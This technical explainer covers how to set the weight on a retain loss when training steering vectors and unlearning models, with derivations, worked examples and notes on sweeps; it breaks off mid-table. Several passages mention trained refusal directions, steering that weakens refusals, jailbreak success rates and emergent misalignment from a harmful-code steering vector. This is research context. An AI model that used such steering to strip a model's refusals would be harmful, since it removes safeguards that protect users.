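# Setting the Retain-Penalty Weight When Training Steering Vectors and Unlearning Models

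## The two losses and the weight that joins them

Steering and unlearning are two ways to change the behaviour of a trained language model. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Each of its layers passes on a list of numbers for every token, called activations, and the model's weights are the stored numbers that turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. A steering vector is a direction that an engineer adds to the activations, or removes from them, while the model runs, which changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or behaviour, and it avoids the expense of retraining from scratch without the unwanted data.

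Training a steering vector or unlearning model usually involves two losses. A loss is a number that measures how far a model is from what its trainer wants, and training adjusts some set of parameters to reduce it. One loss rewards the intended change, and the other penalises change everywhere else. The trainer has to choose how much weight to give the penalty.

### A vector trained for one behaviour

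Suppose an engineer wants a model to include a certain concept in its replies. She collects replies that include it, adds a vector at one layer of the frozen model, and adjusts the vector by gradient descent until the model gives those replies a high probability. Such a vector has very few parameters. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes one with 2,048, added at layer 14.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured how such training affects the rest of a model's behaviour. One method they compared, SSV, trains an additive vector on example responses with an ordinary language-modelling loss. They applied it to Gemma-2-2B-it, a small open model, and had a second model score each reply from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. Averaged over 50 concepts, the concept score rose by 0.706, while relevance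 fell by 0.541 and fluency by 0.348. They had chosen the vector strength that gave the best combined score on all three criteria, so a carelessly large vector does not explain the losses. When they switched the prompts from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the concept gain was nearly the same (0.679), but the loss in relevance grew to 0.767 and the loss in fluency to 0.522.

The sizes come from an automated judge's scores of a two-billion-parameter model, so they may not hold for larger models. The effect is also possible with less damage. A-PSR, another trained method in the same comparison, varies the strength of its intervention from token to token. It gained 1.312 on the concept and lost 0.484 on relevance and only 0.068 on fluency.

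The damage from SSV is unsurprising, because its vector was optimised with a loss computed only on replies that contain the concept. That loss does not measure what happens on other prompts, so gradient descent can lower it in ways that harm the model's replies to them. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "oversteering" in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*. The vector drives activations away from the region that the model produces naturally, and the text degrades. Steering can also damage the content of replies. The post *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* reports that a vector optimised on a single example to make a model write harmful code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

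### A model trained to forget

In the second case, a developer has to remove a set of facts from a model, perhaps because they are private or under copyright. The examples to be forgotten form the forget set. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct text. The obvious method is to do the reverse on the forget set, using gradient ascent to increase the cross-entropy.

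Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) observe in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* that gradient ascent suppresses the facts but also degrades the model on unrelated data. They fault the loss, cross-entropy, for having no upper bound. A model that gives a forbidden sentence a probability of one in a hundred has a cross-entropy of 4.6 on it. At one in a million, the cross-entropy is 13.8. The model is very unlikely to produce the sentence in either case, but gradient ascent keeps changing the weights to raise the loss from the first value to the second and beyond. The gradients can explode along the way. Because the forget set is normally far smaller than everything the model should keep, repairing the lost abilities afterwards is difficult and resource-intensive.

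### The weighted sum

The standard remedy is the same in both cases. The trainer gathers a second collection of examples, the retain set, on which behaviour should stay as it is, and computes a second loss there. Training then minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{target}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The target loss rewards the intended change. In unlearning, it is computed on the forget set and is often called the forget loss. The retain loss penalises change on the retain set. The weighted-sum objective is the target loss plus the retain loss multiplied by a fixed coefficient λ, the retain weight.

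The symbol θ stands for whatever training may change. For a steering vector, θ is the vector itself, a few thousand numbers, and anyone can switch off its effect by not adding it. For unlearning, θ is some or all of the model's weights, up to seven billion numbers in a model such as Llama-2-7B, and the change is built into the model.

Notation varies between papers. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) write the retain weight as α, the letter Yang and colleagues use for the strength of a steering vector. Some objectives have more than two terms. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) train a single direction that controls whether a model refuses requests, using two target losses, weighted 1.0 and 0.2, and a retain loss weighted 1.0. If the objective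 is a reward to maximise, as in the 2026 steering paper by Entesari and colleagues, the retain term is subtracted, but the trade-off is the same.

The weight λ matters mainly because reducing the two losses usually requires moving θ in conflicting directions. In *BLUR*, Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025) tracked the gradients of both losses while Llama-2-7B unlearned a set of news articles, and found that the cosine of the angle between them stayed mostly negative. A step that reduces one loss therefore tends to raise the other, and λ determines which loss falls and which rises. The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of both losses.

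### Three retain losses

Papers use three main formulas for the retain loss. They protect different things.

The first is cross-entropy on retained text. For prompts *x* with correct responses *y* in the retain set, it is

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the changed model gives to the response, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This protects the model's ability to produce those responses. The original model appears nowhere in the formula, so the loss does not start at zero and training can push it below its starting value. Entesari and colleagues, in the unlearning paper, regard that as a fault. The original model is already good on the retain set, and holding the loss where it stands would be enough. Driving it lower invites overfitting to the retain set and makes forgetting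 harder.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) makes the comparison with the original model explicit. It measures how far one probability distribution over next tokens lies from another, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the two are equal. Wollschläger and colleagues compute it with the original model's distribution $p_0$ first and the changed model's distribution $p_\theta$ second, and average over a set *I* of token positions:

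$$L_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{t} p_0(t \mid i)\,\log\frac{p_0(t \mid i)}{p_\theta(t \mid i)}.$$

The inner sum runs over every token *t* in the vocabulary. For example, if the vocabulary had only two tokens, and the original model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the changed model gave them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence would be 0.037 nats. In their experiment, the prompts are harmless instructions, and the positions are the last token of the prompt's template and 29 tokens that the model generated without intervention.

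KL divergence protects the model's full range of responses on the retain prompts, including the less likely ones. It requires only prompts and the original model, not correct answers, so it preserves the model's mistakes as well as its knowledge. Yang and colleagues found that some weak steering interventions raise scores on tasks they were not aimed at, and a KL term would penalise such a gain as drift.

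The KL value depends on the order of the two distributions and on whether it is averaged over tokens. KL divergence is not symmetric, so the toy example gives 0.044 when the distributions are swapped. Wollschläger and colleagues put the original model first, while Entesari and colleagues, in the steering paper, put the steered model first. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), whose method *CANS* rescales individual neurons, define the divergence over whole continuations of *T* tokens and do not divide by *T*, so the same drift gives a value roughly *T* times as large as a per-token average.

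Wu and colleagues use KL divergence on general text as a proxy for overall capability. They found that drift on such text is related to scores on capability tests, but they caution that the proxy is not a guarantee. Using it, they cut the success rate of harmful requests against Qwen3-4B from 15.50% to 1.75%, while the average capability score fell by 1.11 points.

The third formula leaves the output aside and compares activations at some layer *l*:

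$$L_{\text{act}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big\lVert h^{(l)}_\theta(x) - h^{(l)}_0(x) \big\rVert_2^2,$$

with *h*<sub>0</sub> for the frozen original and *h*<sub>θ</sub> for the changed model. It protects the internal representation of the retained text at that layer, and whatever later layers compute from it. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, train a steering vector in this way. Both of their losses are squared distances, joined by a weight λ: one keeps the new vector's effect close to that of an existing vector on prompts where the effect is wanted, the other keeps activations close to those of the unsteered model on harmful prompts. They compare activations at a layer after the one where the vector enters. At the entry layer the comparison would be useless, since the difference there is simply the added vector, whatever the prompt.

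Squared distance in activation space is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changes. Entesari and colleagues point out in the steering paper that two vectors of equal length can change the token probabilities by very different amounts. The size of the loss also depends on how large the activations are at the chosen layer.

### Methods and benchmarks that recur

Researchers began adding a retain term before 2025, and a few unlearning methods from that period still serve as baselines. Reisizadeh and colleagues write several of them in a common notation, where GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO share the cross-entropy retain loss and differ only in the target loss.

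- **GradDiff** is gradient ascent on the forget set with a retain term added. It keeps the unbounded target loss.
- **NPO** (negative preference optimization) treats the forget set as examples of bad answers. Its loss is $\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + (\pi_\theta/\pi_0)^\beta\big)$, where the ratio compares the probability of the forgotten text under the changed and the original model and β is a constant. As the ratio falls towards zero the loss does too, so it has a floor.
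- **SimNPO** drops the original model from the NPO loss and divides the log-probability by the length of the response.
- **RMU** (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on activations. It pushes those of the forget set towards a fixed random vector and holds those of the retain set in place with the squared-distance loss above. Dang and colleagues argue that the misdirected activations lower the model's confidence in its next token, which yields wrong or nonsensical answers.

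Three benchmarks supply most of the forget and retain sets. TOFU consists of questions and answers about fictitious authors. In MUSE, the model must forget news articles or books. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security.

Researchers run MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, after the intervention to see whether anything has broken outside the retain set. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports the accuracy of steered models on 2,000 randomly chosen MMLU questions. A steady score suggests that the model has kept its general knowledge, but it does not rule out the kind of harm that Yang and colleagues measured in free text, where replies became less fluent and strayed from the instruction.

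### A fixed weight or a stated limit

The usual way to set the trade-off is to fix λ before training; Reisizadeh and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all existing unlearning work did so. The alternative is to choose a divergence budget ε, the most retain loss that is acceptable, and minimise the target loss subject to $L_{\text{retain}} \le \varepsilon$. Entesari and colleagues do this for unlearning, with a multiplier that adjusts automatically during training, and Wu and colleagues set a budget for their neuron rescaling. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, apply the idea to steering vectors that weaken a model's refusals. They set limits on two losses; a weighted sum would have required tuning two coefficients by hand for every vector and every strength.

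## What a given weight means, and why it does not carry over

A fixed λ sets an exchange rate between the two losses. A trainer who chooses λ = 2 accepts up to 2 extra units of target loss for every unit of retain loss she saves. The reason lies in the point where training comes to rest. The gradient of a loss, written ∇, lists its slope with respect to every trained parameter, and at a minimum of the weighted sum the total gradient is zero:

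$$\nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta^*) = -\lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta^*).$$

At a minimum of the combined loss, the gradients of the target loss and the retain loss point in opposite directions, and the target gradient is λ times as long. Any small move that lowers the retain loss by 0.01 therefore raises the target loss by 0.01λ.

The same number is the slope of the Pareto frontier, the set of results that no other available result beats on both efficacy and retention. If the trainer changes λ slightly, the solution moves by some small dθ, and

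$$dL_{\text{target}} = \nabla L_{\text{target}}\cdot d\theta = -\lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{retain}}\cdot d\theta = -\lambda\, dL_{\text{retain}}.$$

On a plot with retain loss on the horizontal axis and target loss on the vertical, the frontier has slope −λ at the solution.

Both statements assume that training has reached a minimum. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, connect the weight to an explicit limit on the retain loss. If both losses are convex, there is a λ (the Lagrange multiplier of the limit) at which the best solution within the limit also minimises the weighted sum. Neural network losses are rarely convex, and even when they are, nobody knows the multiplier in advance. Ramirez et al. argue that a coefficient has no meaning on its own, because it only weighs one function against another and the two may have different units.

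### A steering vector with one adjustable number

A very small model shows how λ turns into a gain and a cost. Fix the direction of a steering vector and train only its length *c*. For a small step, the gain on the target is roughly *g*·*c*, where *g* is the benefit per unit of length. The KL divergence from the original model grows with the square of the step:

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} F c^2.$$

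The formula has no term proportional to *c* because KL is zero at *c* = 0 and never negative, so its slope there must be zero. *F*, the Fisher information along the direction, measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to a step in that direction. In their steering paper, Entesari and colleagues prove the formula for vectors added just before the output layer. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends it to intermediate layers, and *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) uses it to explain why vectors of equal length can differ in KL.

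Entesari and colleagues also explain *F* in terms of logits, the raw scores that a language model computes for every token and converts into probabilities. *F* is the variance of the logit shifts caused by one unit of steering, with each token weighted by its original probability. A vector that raises every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, so *F* = 0. In a two-token vocabulary with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a vector that raises only the second logit, by 1 per unit of length, has *F* = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

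Training minimises −*gc* + λ·½*Fc*². Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$c^* = \frac{g}{\lambda F}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{g^2}{\lambda F}, \qquad \text{KL} = \frac{g^2}{2\lambda^2 F}.$$

Solving the last expression for λ gives the weight that a KL budget κ implies:

$$\lambda = \frac{g}{\sqrt{2\kappa F}}.$$

The following values all use *g* = 2.

| Sensitivity *F* | λ | Length *c*\* | Gain | KL (nats) |
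|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 2.24 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.100 |
| 16 | 2.24 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.025 |
| 16 | 1.12 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.100 |

Doubling λ halves the gain and cuts the KL to a quarter. Raising λ from 1 to 2 lowers the gain by 0.5 and the KL by 0.375 nats. The average loss is 1.33 units of gain per nat, which lies between the two weights, as expected.

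The lower rows show what happens when an engineer reuses λ in a new setting. She wants a KL of 0.1 and finds that λ = 2.24 achieves it. She then trains a vector along a direction four times as sensitive, with the same λ. The KL comes out at 0.025, a quarter of what she was willing to accept, and the gain is half of what a KL of 0.1 would have allowed. If the new direction had been less sensitive than the first, the KL would have exceeded 0.1. She can't detect either problem from λ alone.

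For a full vector instead of a single length, *F* becomes a matrix *G* and *g* becomes a vector *q* of benefits per unit along each coordinate. If *G* is invertible, the solution is $G^{-1}q/\lambda$. For small steps, λ therefore sets only the length of the trained vector, while *G* and *q* determine its direction. Wang and colleagues solve the same problem by fixing the gain and minimising the KL. Their multiplier is the extra KL, in nats, needed for each additional unit of gain, which equals 1/λ.

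### Large steps

The formula is accurate only for small steps. In the two-token example, a step of length 0.1 gives 0.00045 nats by the formula, while the exact KL is 0.00046 with the original distribution first and 0.00047 with the steered one first. A step of length 0.81 changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. The formula then gives 0.030, while the exact values are 0.037 and 0.044, in the same order. Entesari and colleagues note that the approximation can be larger or smaller than the KL, so it is not a reliable upper bound.

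For very large steps, the KL depends heavily on the order of the distributions. At a step length of 10, the KL in the same example is 6.70 nats with the original distribution first and 2.30 nats with the steered one first. With longer steps, the first value keeps growing, while the second levels off at −log 0.1 because the steered model then always picks the second token and cannot move further from the original.

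The loss also flattens in real models. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text while varying the strength of steering vectors. It rose roughly with the square of the strength near zero and reached a plateau at large strengths. Language models normalise their activations before the output layer, so a very large vector overwhelms the prompt's contribution, and making it larger changes nothing.

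The retain penalty affects training only through its gradient, which is close to zero where the retain loss plateaus. If large steps early in training move the vector onto such a plateau, even a high λ may not bring it back.

### The first step

A KL penalty has no effect on the first step of gradient descent away from the original model, so that step is the same whether λ is 0.1 or 100. Entesari and colleagues show that, at any fixed text, the gradient of the KL with respect to the steering vector is exactly *F* times the vector. The gradient is therefore zero when the vector is zero, as is the gradient of the squared distance between activations.

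The penalty therefore takes time to act, and how much time depends on λ. With learning rate η (the factor that converts a gradient into a step), each step multiplies the distance between *c* and *c*\* by 1 − ηλ*F*. If η = 0.01, *g* = 2 and *F* = 4, 50 steps close 98% of the distance at λ = 2 but only 18% at λ = 0.1, where *c* ends at 0.91 and the solution is at 5. The slope of the frontier at 0.91 is about 0.55, so a trainer who reports λ = 0.1 has in effect used a weight more than five times as high. Once λ exceeds 50, each step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges.

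Cross-entropy on retained text usually does pull on the first step, because the original model rarely fits the retain set perfectly. Suppose steering raises this loss at a rate *a* per unit of length from the start, and that its curvature is again *F*. The solution becomes

$$c^* = \frac{g - \lambda a}{\lambda F}.$$

With *g* = 2 and *a* = 0.5, any λ above 4 makes *c*\* negative, so training pushes the vector away from the behaviour it was meant to produce. Under a KL penalty, a high λ shortens the vector but never reverses its direction.

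The size of *a* depends on the retain set. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove, for a simplified model that has learned its data perfectly, that the cross-entropy on those data has no linear term, and their curves on web text are also U-shaped around zero. So for retained text that resembles the training data, cross-entropy behaves much like KL near zero. Unlearning adjusts far more parameters than steering does, and a model with billions of them will nearly always have some direction that lowers the loss on a particular retain set. Following such a direction is the overfitting that Entesari and colleagues warn about in their unlearning paper.

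### Changes of scale

Some changes to a loss have an exact remedy, because they only multiply it by a constant.

| Change | Effect on that loss | λ that keeps the same solution |
|---|---|---|
| Average the retain loss over *T* tokens instead of summing it | ÷ *T* | λ × *T* |
| Measure the retain loss in bits instead of nats | × 1.44 | λ × 0.69 |
| Multiply the target loss by *k* | × *k* | λ × *k* |
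| Average a squared activation distance over *d* coordinates instead of summing it | ÷ *d* | λ × *d* |
| Move an activation-distance loss to a layer where all activations, and the changes in them, are twice as large | × 4 | λ ÷ 4 |

The factors can be large. Entesari and colleagues, in the steering paper, sum the KL over replies of up to 512 tokens. In one test their method finished with a summed KL of 47.5 nats, which is much larger than the budgets above but may be as little as 0.09 nats per token. Their weight of 1 on the sum corresponds to a weight of 512 on the per-token average of a full-length reply.

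They used that weight of 1 for two tasks whose rewards have quite different scales. In the first, a reward model scored replies to everyday questions, and the best replies scored around 9 or 10. In the second, a programming task, the reward was the fraction of tests passed, between 0 and 1. They cite a standard result that if steering could produce any distribution over replies, the optimal one would multiply the original probability of each reply by a factor proportional to exp(*R*/λ), where *R* is its reward. With λ = 1, the probability of a reply relative to one that scores 3 points lower would rise by a factor of 20. The probability of a program that passes every test relative to one that passes none would rise by a factor of only 2.7. A steering vector can only approximate this optimum, but the same λ is a much heavier penalty on the programming task.

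### Changes that no constant can undo

When replies vary in length, the averaging method also matters. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch counts long replies more, while averaging within each reply and then across replies counts every reply equally. The ratio between the two averages changes from batch to batch.

The mix of forget and retain examples also changes the effective weight. If a batch contains both kinds and the code divides each loss sum by the size of the whole batch, the effective weight is λ times the ratio of retain to forget examples. With 12 forget examples and 4 retain examples, setting λ to 1 gives an effective weight of one third.

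The choice of retain prompts has a subtler effect, because *F* is an average over them. Suppose an engineer doubles her retain set by adding prompts on which the vector has no effect. In the example with *g* = 2, *F* = 4 and λ = 1, *F* falls to 2 and the trained length doubles to 1. The KL on the original prompts rises from 0.5 to 2.0 nats, even though λ is the same and the retain set is larger.

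Both directions of the KL equal ½*Fc*² to second order, so reversing it makes no difference for small steps. At larger steps the two directions differ, and the correction depends on where the solution lies.

λ depends on the layer and the direction through the ratio of *g* to √*F*. Activation size alone cancels out under a KL penalty. If activations double, the vector must double to have the same effect, so *g* halves, *F* falls to a quarter, and the implied weight $g/\sqrt{2\kappa F}$ stays the same. The ratio can still differ between directions for the same concept in the same model. Wang and colleagues compared their computed directions with those of existing methods on three grammatical changes, such as turning "run" into "runs". On GPT-2 Small, at equal change in the target, their directions caused less KL on unrelated tokens, by median factors of 1.4 to 6.5 depending on the method.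 In the one-number model, KL at a fixed gain is proportional to *F*/*g*², so the weights that meet a common budget would differ by the square roots of those factors, roughly 1.2 to 2.5. This conversion is rough, because they measured KL on unrelated tokens and the steps were not always small.

A budget avoids part of this problem. As Ramirez and colleagues argue, a limit has the units of the quantity it limits, so it transfers more naturally between models and tasks than a coefficient does. A KL of 0.1 nats per token is the same amount of drift at *F* = 4 and at *F* = 16. That value still depends on the retain prompts, the order of the distributions in the KL and how it is averaged.

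### Target losses without a floor

Everything so far assumes that the weighted sum has a minimum. With gradient ascent on the forget set it may not, because the forget loss is unbounded and each further unit drop in log-probability lowers the sum by as much as the first. An unlearning run can change billions of parameters, and the retain set is almost insensitive to changes along some directions. Along those directions *F* is close to zero, so *c*\* = *g*/(λ*F*) is enormous for any reasonable λ. The run then ends only when the trainer stops it, so two trainers who use the same λ but different numbers of steps will get different models, and no fixed weight describes the trade-off for the whole run.

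NPO, the bounded alternative to gradient ascent, has a milder version of the problem. The derivative of its loss with respect to the log-probability of the forgotten text is

$$\frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta},$$

where *r* is the ratio of the text's probability under the changed model to that under the original. At the start *r* = 1 and the derivative is 1. With β = 0.1, once a 20-token sentence has become ten times less likely at every token, the derivative is 0.02. The forget side now pulls about fifty times more weakly per unit of log-probability, so an unchanged λ favours retention far more than it did at the start. This is usually welcome, since the sentence is already gone, but the balance at the end of the run is different from the one the trainer set.

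The scale of a target loss is easier to judge when the loss has a known minimum. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to keep one domain, either medicine or mathematics, and forget everything else. The forget loss pushes the model's predictions on its own generated text towards a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, this loss cannot fall below −log *V* per token, or about −11.8 nats for 128,000 tokens.

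### Converting between conventions

Some papers attach λ to the retain loss, some attach it to the forget loss, and some split a total weight of 1 between the two. A high λ can therefore mean strong retention in one paper and strong forgetting in another. To compare them, one can divide each objective by the coefficient of its target loss.

| Objective | Equivalent retain weight |
|---|---|
| target + λ · retain | λ |
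| λ · target + retain | 1/λ |
| λ · target + (1 − λ) · retain | (1 − λ)/λ |
| *a* · target + *b* · retain | *b*/*a* |

Sasaki and colleagues use the split form, with λ on the forget loss. They tried values from 0.2 to 0.8, and added 0.95 for the OLMo-2 models because training tended to be more stable with more weight on forgetting. With the forget loss weighted at 1, a λ of 0.2 is equivalent to a retain weight of 4, 0.6 to 0.67, and 0.95 to 0.053. Using 0.95 as the retain weight would therefore penalise drift about eighteen times too heavily.

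A weight also carries over poorly within their own study. For OLMo-2-1B, they chose λ = 0.95 when the model was to keep medicine and λ = 0.6 when it was to keep mathematics, so the retain weight differs by a factor of more than 12 with the same method. They nevertheless describe their results as robust to λ, which holds for some models. When Llama-3.2-3B was to keep medicine, the success rate of harmful requests never rose above 0.5% as the retain weight fell from 4 to 0.25. But with OLMo-2-1B, raising λ from 0.6 to 0.95 cut the success rate on one set of harmful questions from 10.1% to zero.

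A paper's text can contradict its formula about which loss the weight multiplies. In *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, Entesari and colleagues multiply the retain loss by λ, but then write that small values may lead to incomplete forgetting while large ones can compromise retention. That would be correct if λ multiplied the forget loss. In their formula, a small λ weakens the penalty on lost retention, and a large one holds back forgetting. The error does not affect their method, which correctly raises λ when the retain loss exceeds its limit.

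Conversion preserves the solution but can change how training reaches it. Dividing the split objective by λ = 0.2 makes every gradient five times as large, so plain gradient descent needs a learning rate one fifth the size to take the same steps. Adam, the optimiser used for most language-model training, scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so a common factor barely affects it. Gradient clipping caps the length of the gradient at a fixed value, so that threshold must also be multiplied by five.

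## Running a sweep over fixed weights

A retain-penalty weight λ that works in one setting rarely works in another, so practitioners usually have to train the same intervention at several values of λ and compare the results. This sweep is simple to run but easy to misread, because the learning rate, training length and steering strength all change the effect of a given λ.

### The procedure in order

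1. Train once with λ = 0 and save checkpoints. At the start and at each checkpoint, record both losses and the norm (the length) of each loss's gradient. This run shows how strong the target effect gets without a penalty and how much damage comes with it. If the retain loss hardly rises, either the intervention needs no penalty or the retain prompts fail to register its side effects.
2. Estimate a central value for λ. At a minimum of the weighted sum, the target gradient is λ times as long as the retain gradient. The ratio of the two norms at a checkpoint is therefore a rough estimate of the λ that would bring training to rest near that point. The most useful checkpoint is one whose retain loss the trainer would accept.
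3. Set a logarithmic grid around that value. Nine values, each about three times the one before, cover four orders of magnitude.
4. Include the λ = 0 run at one end. At the other end, raise λ until the target effect disappears.
5. Hold the steering strength fixed. Vary the learning rate and the number of steps together with λ, or at least check that longer training leaves the results unchanged.
6. Repeat each setting with at least three random seeds.
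7. Score the results on prompts that played no part in training.

With cross-entropy on retained text, the ratio of the gradient norms at the start of training is usually good enough for step 2. KL divergence and squared activation distance have zero gradient until the model changes, so their ratio has to be measured at a later checkpoint. In the one-number model with *g* = 2 and *F* = 4, the ratio at length *c* is 2/(4*c*). It is 5 at a length of 0.1 and 1 at a length of 0.5, which matches the weight whose solution is 0.5, λ = 1. In a real model, the two gradients rarely point in exactly opposite directions. Multiplying the ratio by minus the cosine of the angle between them corrects for some of this, so a cosine of −0.5 halves the estimate.

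The central value can be far from 1. Wollschläger and colleagues use a weight of 200 in one variant of their steering method, on an added loss built from squared differences between cosines, which are small. Norm ratios would probably also have given different starting points for the two steering tasks on which Entesari and colleagues used λ = 1.

The upper end of the sweep depends on the retain loss. Under a KL penalty, a steering vector shrinks towards zero as λ rises, which restores the original model. Under cross-entropy, a high λ produces a model fine-tuned on the retain set, which can be very different from the original. Sasaki and colleagues trained such a model as a baseline by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on mathematics alone, and the success rate of one set of harmful questions rose from 7% to 61%. The 61% is therefore the right reference for the upper end of that sweep.

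Nine weights, three learning rates and three seeds make 81 runs. For comparison, *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to write candidate unlearning losses, trains a model with each one, and refines the best. The system took 10 to 20 hours to search over 65 candidates on two A100 GPUs, training small added matrices instead of the full weights. At that pace, 81 runs would take roughly 12 to 25 hours.

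Selecting the best of many runs also biases its score upwards, so the trainer needs fresh data for the final measurement. Batorski and Swoboda tested how well a winning loss transfers. They searched for a loss on a version of TOFU that removes 5% of the authors, and the winner scored 1.00 on forgetting (one minus the overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones). On the 10% version, with a different model, the same loss scored 0.77, while a loss selected for that setting scored 0.96. Some of the gap must come from the change of task and model, but selection may also contribute.

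### Why a sweep at one learning rate can mislead

The table below uses the one-number model again, with *g* = 2 and *F* = 4. Every run starts at zero and takes 50 steps of gradient descent. The quadratic formula for KL would not hold at the larger lengths, so the table illustrates only the optimisation.

| λ | Length reached at learning rate 0.01 | Length reached at learning rate 0.1 | Length at the minimum |
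|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 9.08 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 4.35 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.05 | diverges | 0.05 |

At the lower learning rate, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 shortens the vector by only 8%, although the two minima differ by a factor of ten, because both runs stopped long before they reached their minima. A trainer who saw only that column might wrongly conclude that the result is robust to λ. At the higher rate, the same change in λ halves the length, but the run at λ = 10 now diverges, which she could easily mistake for a sign that the penalty is too strict.

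Adam does not solve the first problem, because it moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step. Fifty steps at a learning rate of 0.01 therefore cannot take the vector much beyond a length of 0.5.

*Cascade* (Yu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compares unlearning methods on TOFU, and one of its results may be a real case of undertraining. GradDiff cut the probability of the forgotten answers from 0.951 to 0.063 on Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 0.966 to 0.877 on Qwen3-4B. The utility score on Qwen3-4B hardly changed either, going from 0.409 to 0.418. A model that has changed so little will probably look insensitive to λ as well.

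Constants inside the target loss also interact with λ. SimNPO, for example, has two, β and δ. If ℓ is the cross-entropy per token on the forgotten text, the loss pulls ℓ upwards with a force of

$$\frac{2}{1 + e^{\beta(\ell - \delta)}}.$$

With δ = 0 and a memorised text at ℓ = 0.05, the force is 0.98 for β = 1 and 0.90 for β = 4, so the two settings start out almost the same. When ℓ reaches 1, the force is 0.54 for β = 1 and 0.036 for β = 4. The λ that balances the forget loss at that point is therefore 15 times smaller for β = 4, and one can learn little about it from a sweep at β = 1.

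As long as steps are small, doubling a steering vector's strength after training has the same effect as halving λ. If the trainer picks the best strength separately for each λ, she cancels the effect of λ, and all values of λ look equally good.

### A steering sweep that ends in a drop

Wollschläger and colleagues swept the retain weight for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters. Their objective has three terms:

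$$L = \lambda_{\text{abl}} L_{\text{abl}} + \lambda_{\text{add}} L_{\text{add}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}} L_{\text{ret}}.$$

The two target losses are the cross-entropies of the desired responses, one with the trained direction removed from the model's activations and the other with it added. The retain loss is the KL divergence with the direction removed. The sweep varied λ<sub>ret</sub>, which is 1.0 by default, and kept the target weights at their defaults of 1.0 and 0.2, respectively.

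They measured efficacy as the success rate on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. For side effects, they averaged the change in four benchmark scores: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that test for common misconceptions). Raising the weight up to λ<sub>ret</sub> = 4 reduced the side effects with very little loss of efficacy. Above 4, efficacy dropped sharply.

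Several of the weights gave better results on both measures than an untrained direction, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The default weight may not have been one of them, because in the main results for the same model, the trained direction had lower efficacy than the untrained one (67.6% versus 68.5%) and a larger benchmark loss (1.4 points versus 1.0, averaging the published scores). Both gaps are small enough to be noise.

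The average also hides large differences between the benchmarks. With the trained direction, TruthfulQA fell by 2.7 points, GSM8K by 1.7 and ARC-Challenge by 1.2, while MMLU rose by 0.1. A sweep scored on MMLU alone would have shown no side effects at this weight.

The sweep covers only one model, and Wollschläger and colleagues report no repeats over seeds. Seeds may matter, because in the variant with the weight of 200, results varied so much between runs that they trained five candidates for each direction and kept the best. They also used the same default weights for six other models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and the drop could come at a different weight in each.

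A separate sweep on Llama-3-8B varied the two target weights while keeping their sum at 1. Efficacy stayed above 80% for λ<sub>add</sub> between 0.2 and 0.8. When λ<sub>add</sub> was 1, and the other target loss therefore had no weight, efficacy under removal of the direction was only 20%. Without the extreme values, the balance between the two losses would have seemed hardly to matter.

### Sweeps for unlearning

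Sasaki and colleagues report robustness to λ. The table shows how far this holds for two of their models, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, when the models were meant to retain medical knowledge. It gives their settings as retain weights. "Accuracy" is the average over four medical multiple-choice tests. "Harmful" is the success rate of 217 harmful questions. "Jailbreak" is the success rate of 2,000 prompts that wrap harmful questions in text meant to bypass refusals. All three are percentages.

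| Retain weight | 1B accuracy | 1B harmful | 1B jailbreak | 3B accuracy | 3B harmful | 3B jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
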